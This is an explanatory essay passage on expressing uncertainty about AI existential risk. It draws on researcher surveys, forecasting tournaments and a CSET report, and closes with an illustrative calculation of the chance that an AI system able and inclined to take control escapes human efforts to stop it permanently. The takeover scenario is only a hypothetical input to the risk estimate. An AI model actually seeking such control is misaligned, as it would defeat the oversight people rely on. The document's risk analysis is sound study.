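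AI researchers may not notice when they cross into social science. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the London survey, AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research. Yet one of the main disagreements that Rosenberg and colleagues found was about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, which is a question for social scientists.

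Nobody has earned much deference on future capabilities. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses, but point out that their expertise is in AI research. Skilled forecasters have struggled too. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave only a 9.7 per cent probability to progress on AI benchmarks that later occurred.

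When experts know this little, a single probability can hide how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and three more sides that might have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Giving both figures is more honest than picking a number in between, and inspecting one of the three uncertain sides would narrow the range.

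The same approach works for a chain of questions. Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers put the chance of a system able and inclined to take control at 10 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that sociotechnical scholars put the chance that companies and governments would fail to stop such a system at 20 to 80 per cent, and that other experts put the chance that the loss of control would then be permanent at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent loss of control, and multiplying the high figures gives 20 per cent.

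If the sociotechnical scholars proved that companies and governments would certainly fail, the range would become 1 to 25 per cent. If they proved instead that the chance of failure is only 20 per cent, it would become 0.2 to 5 per cent. Their research could greatly change how worried people should be, but in both cases the highest estimate would still be 25 times the lowest. Reducing that ratio would take evidence about machines and survival.
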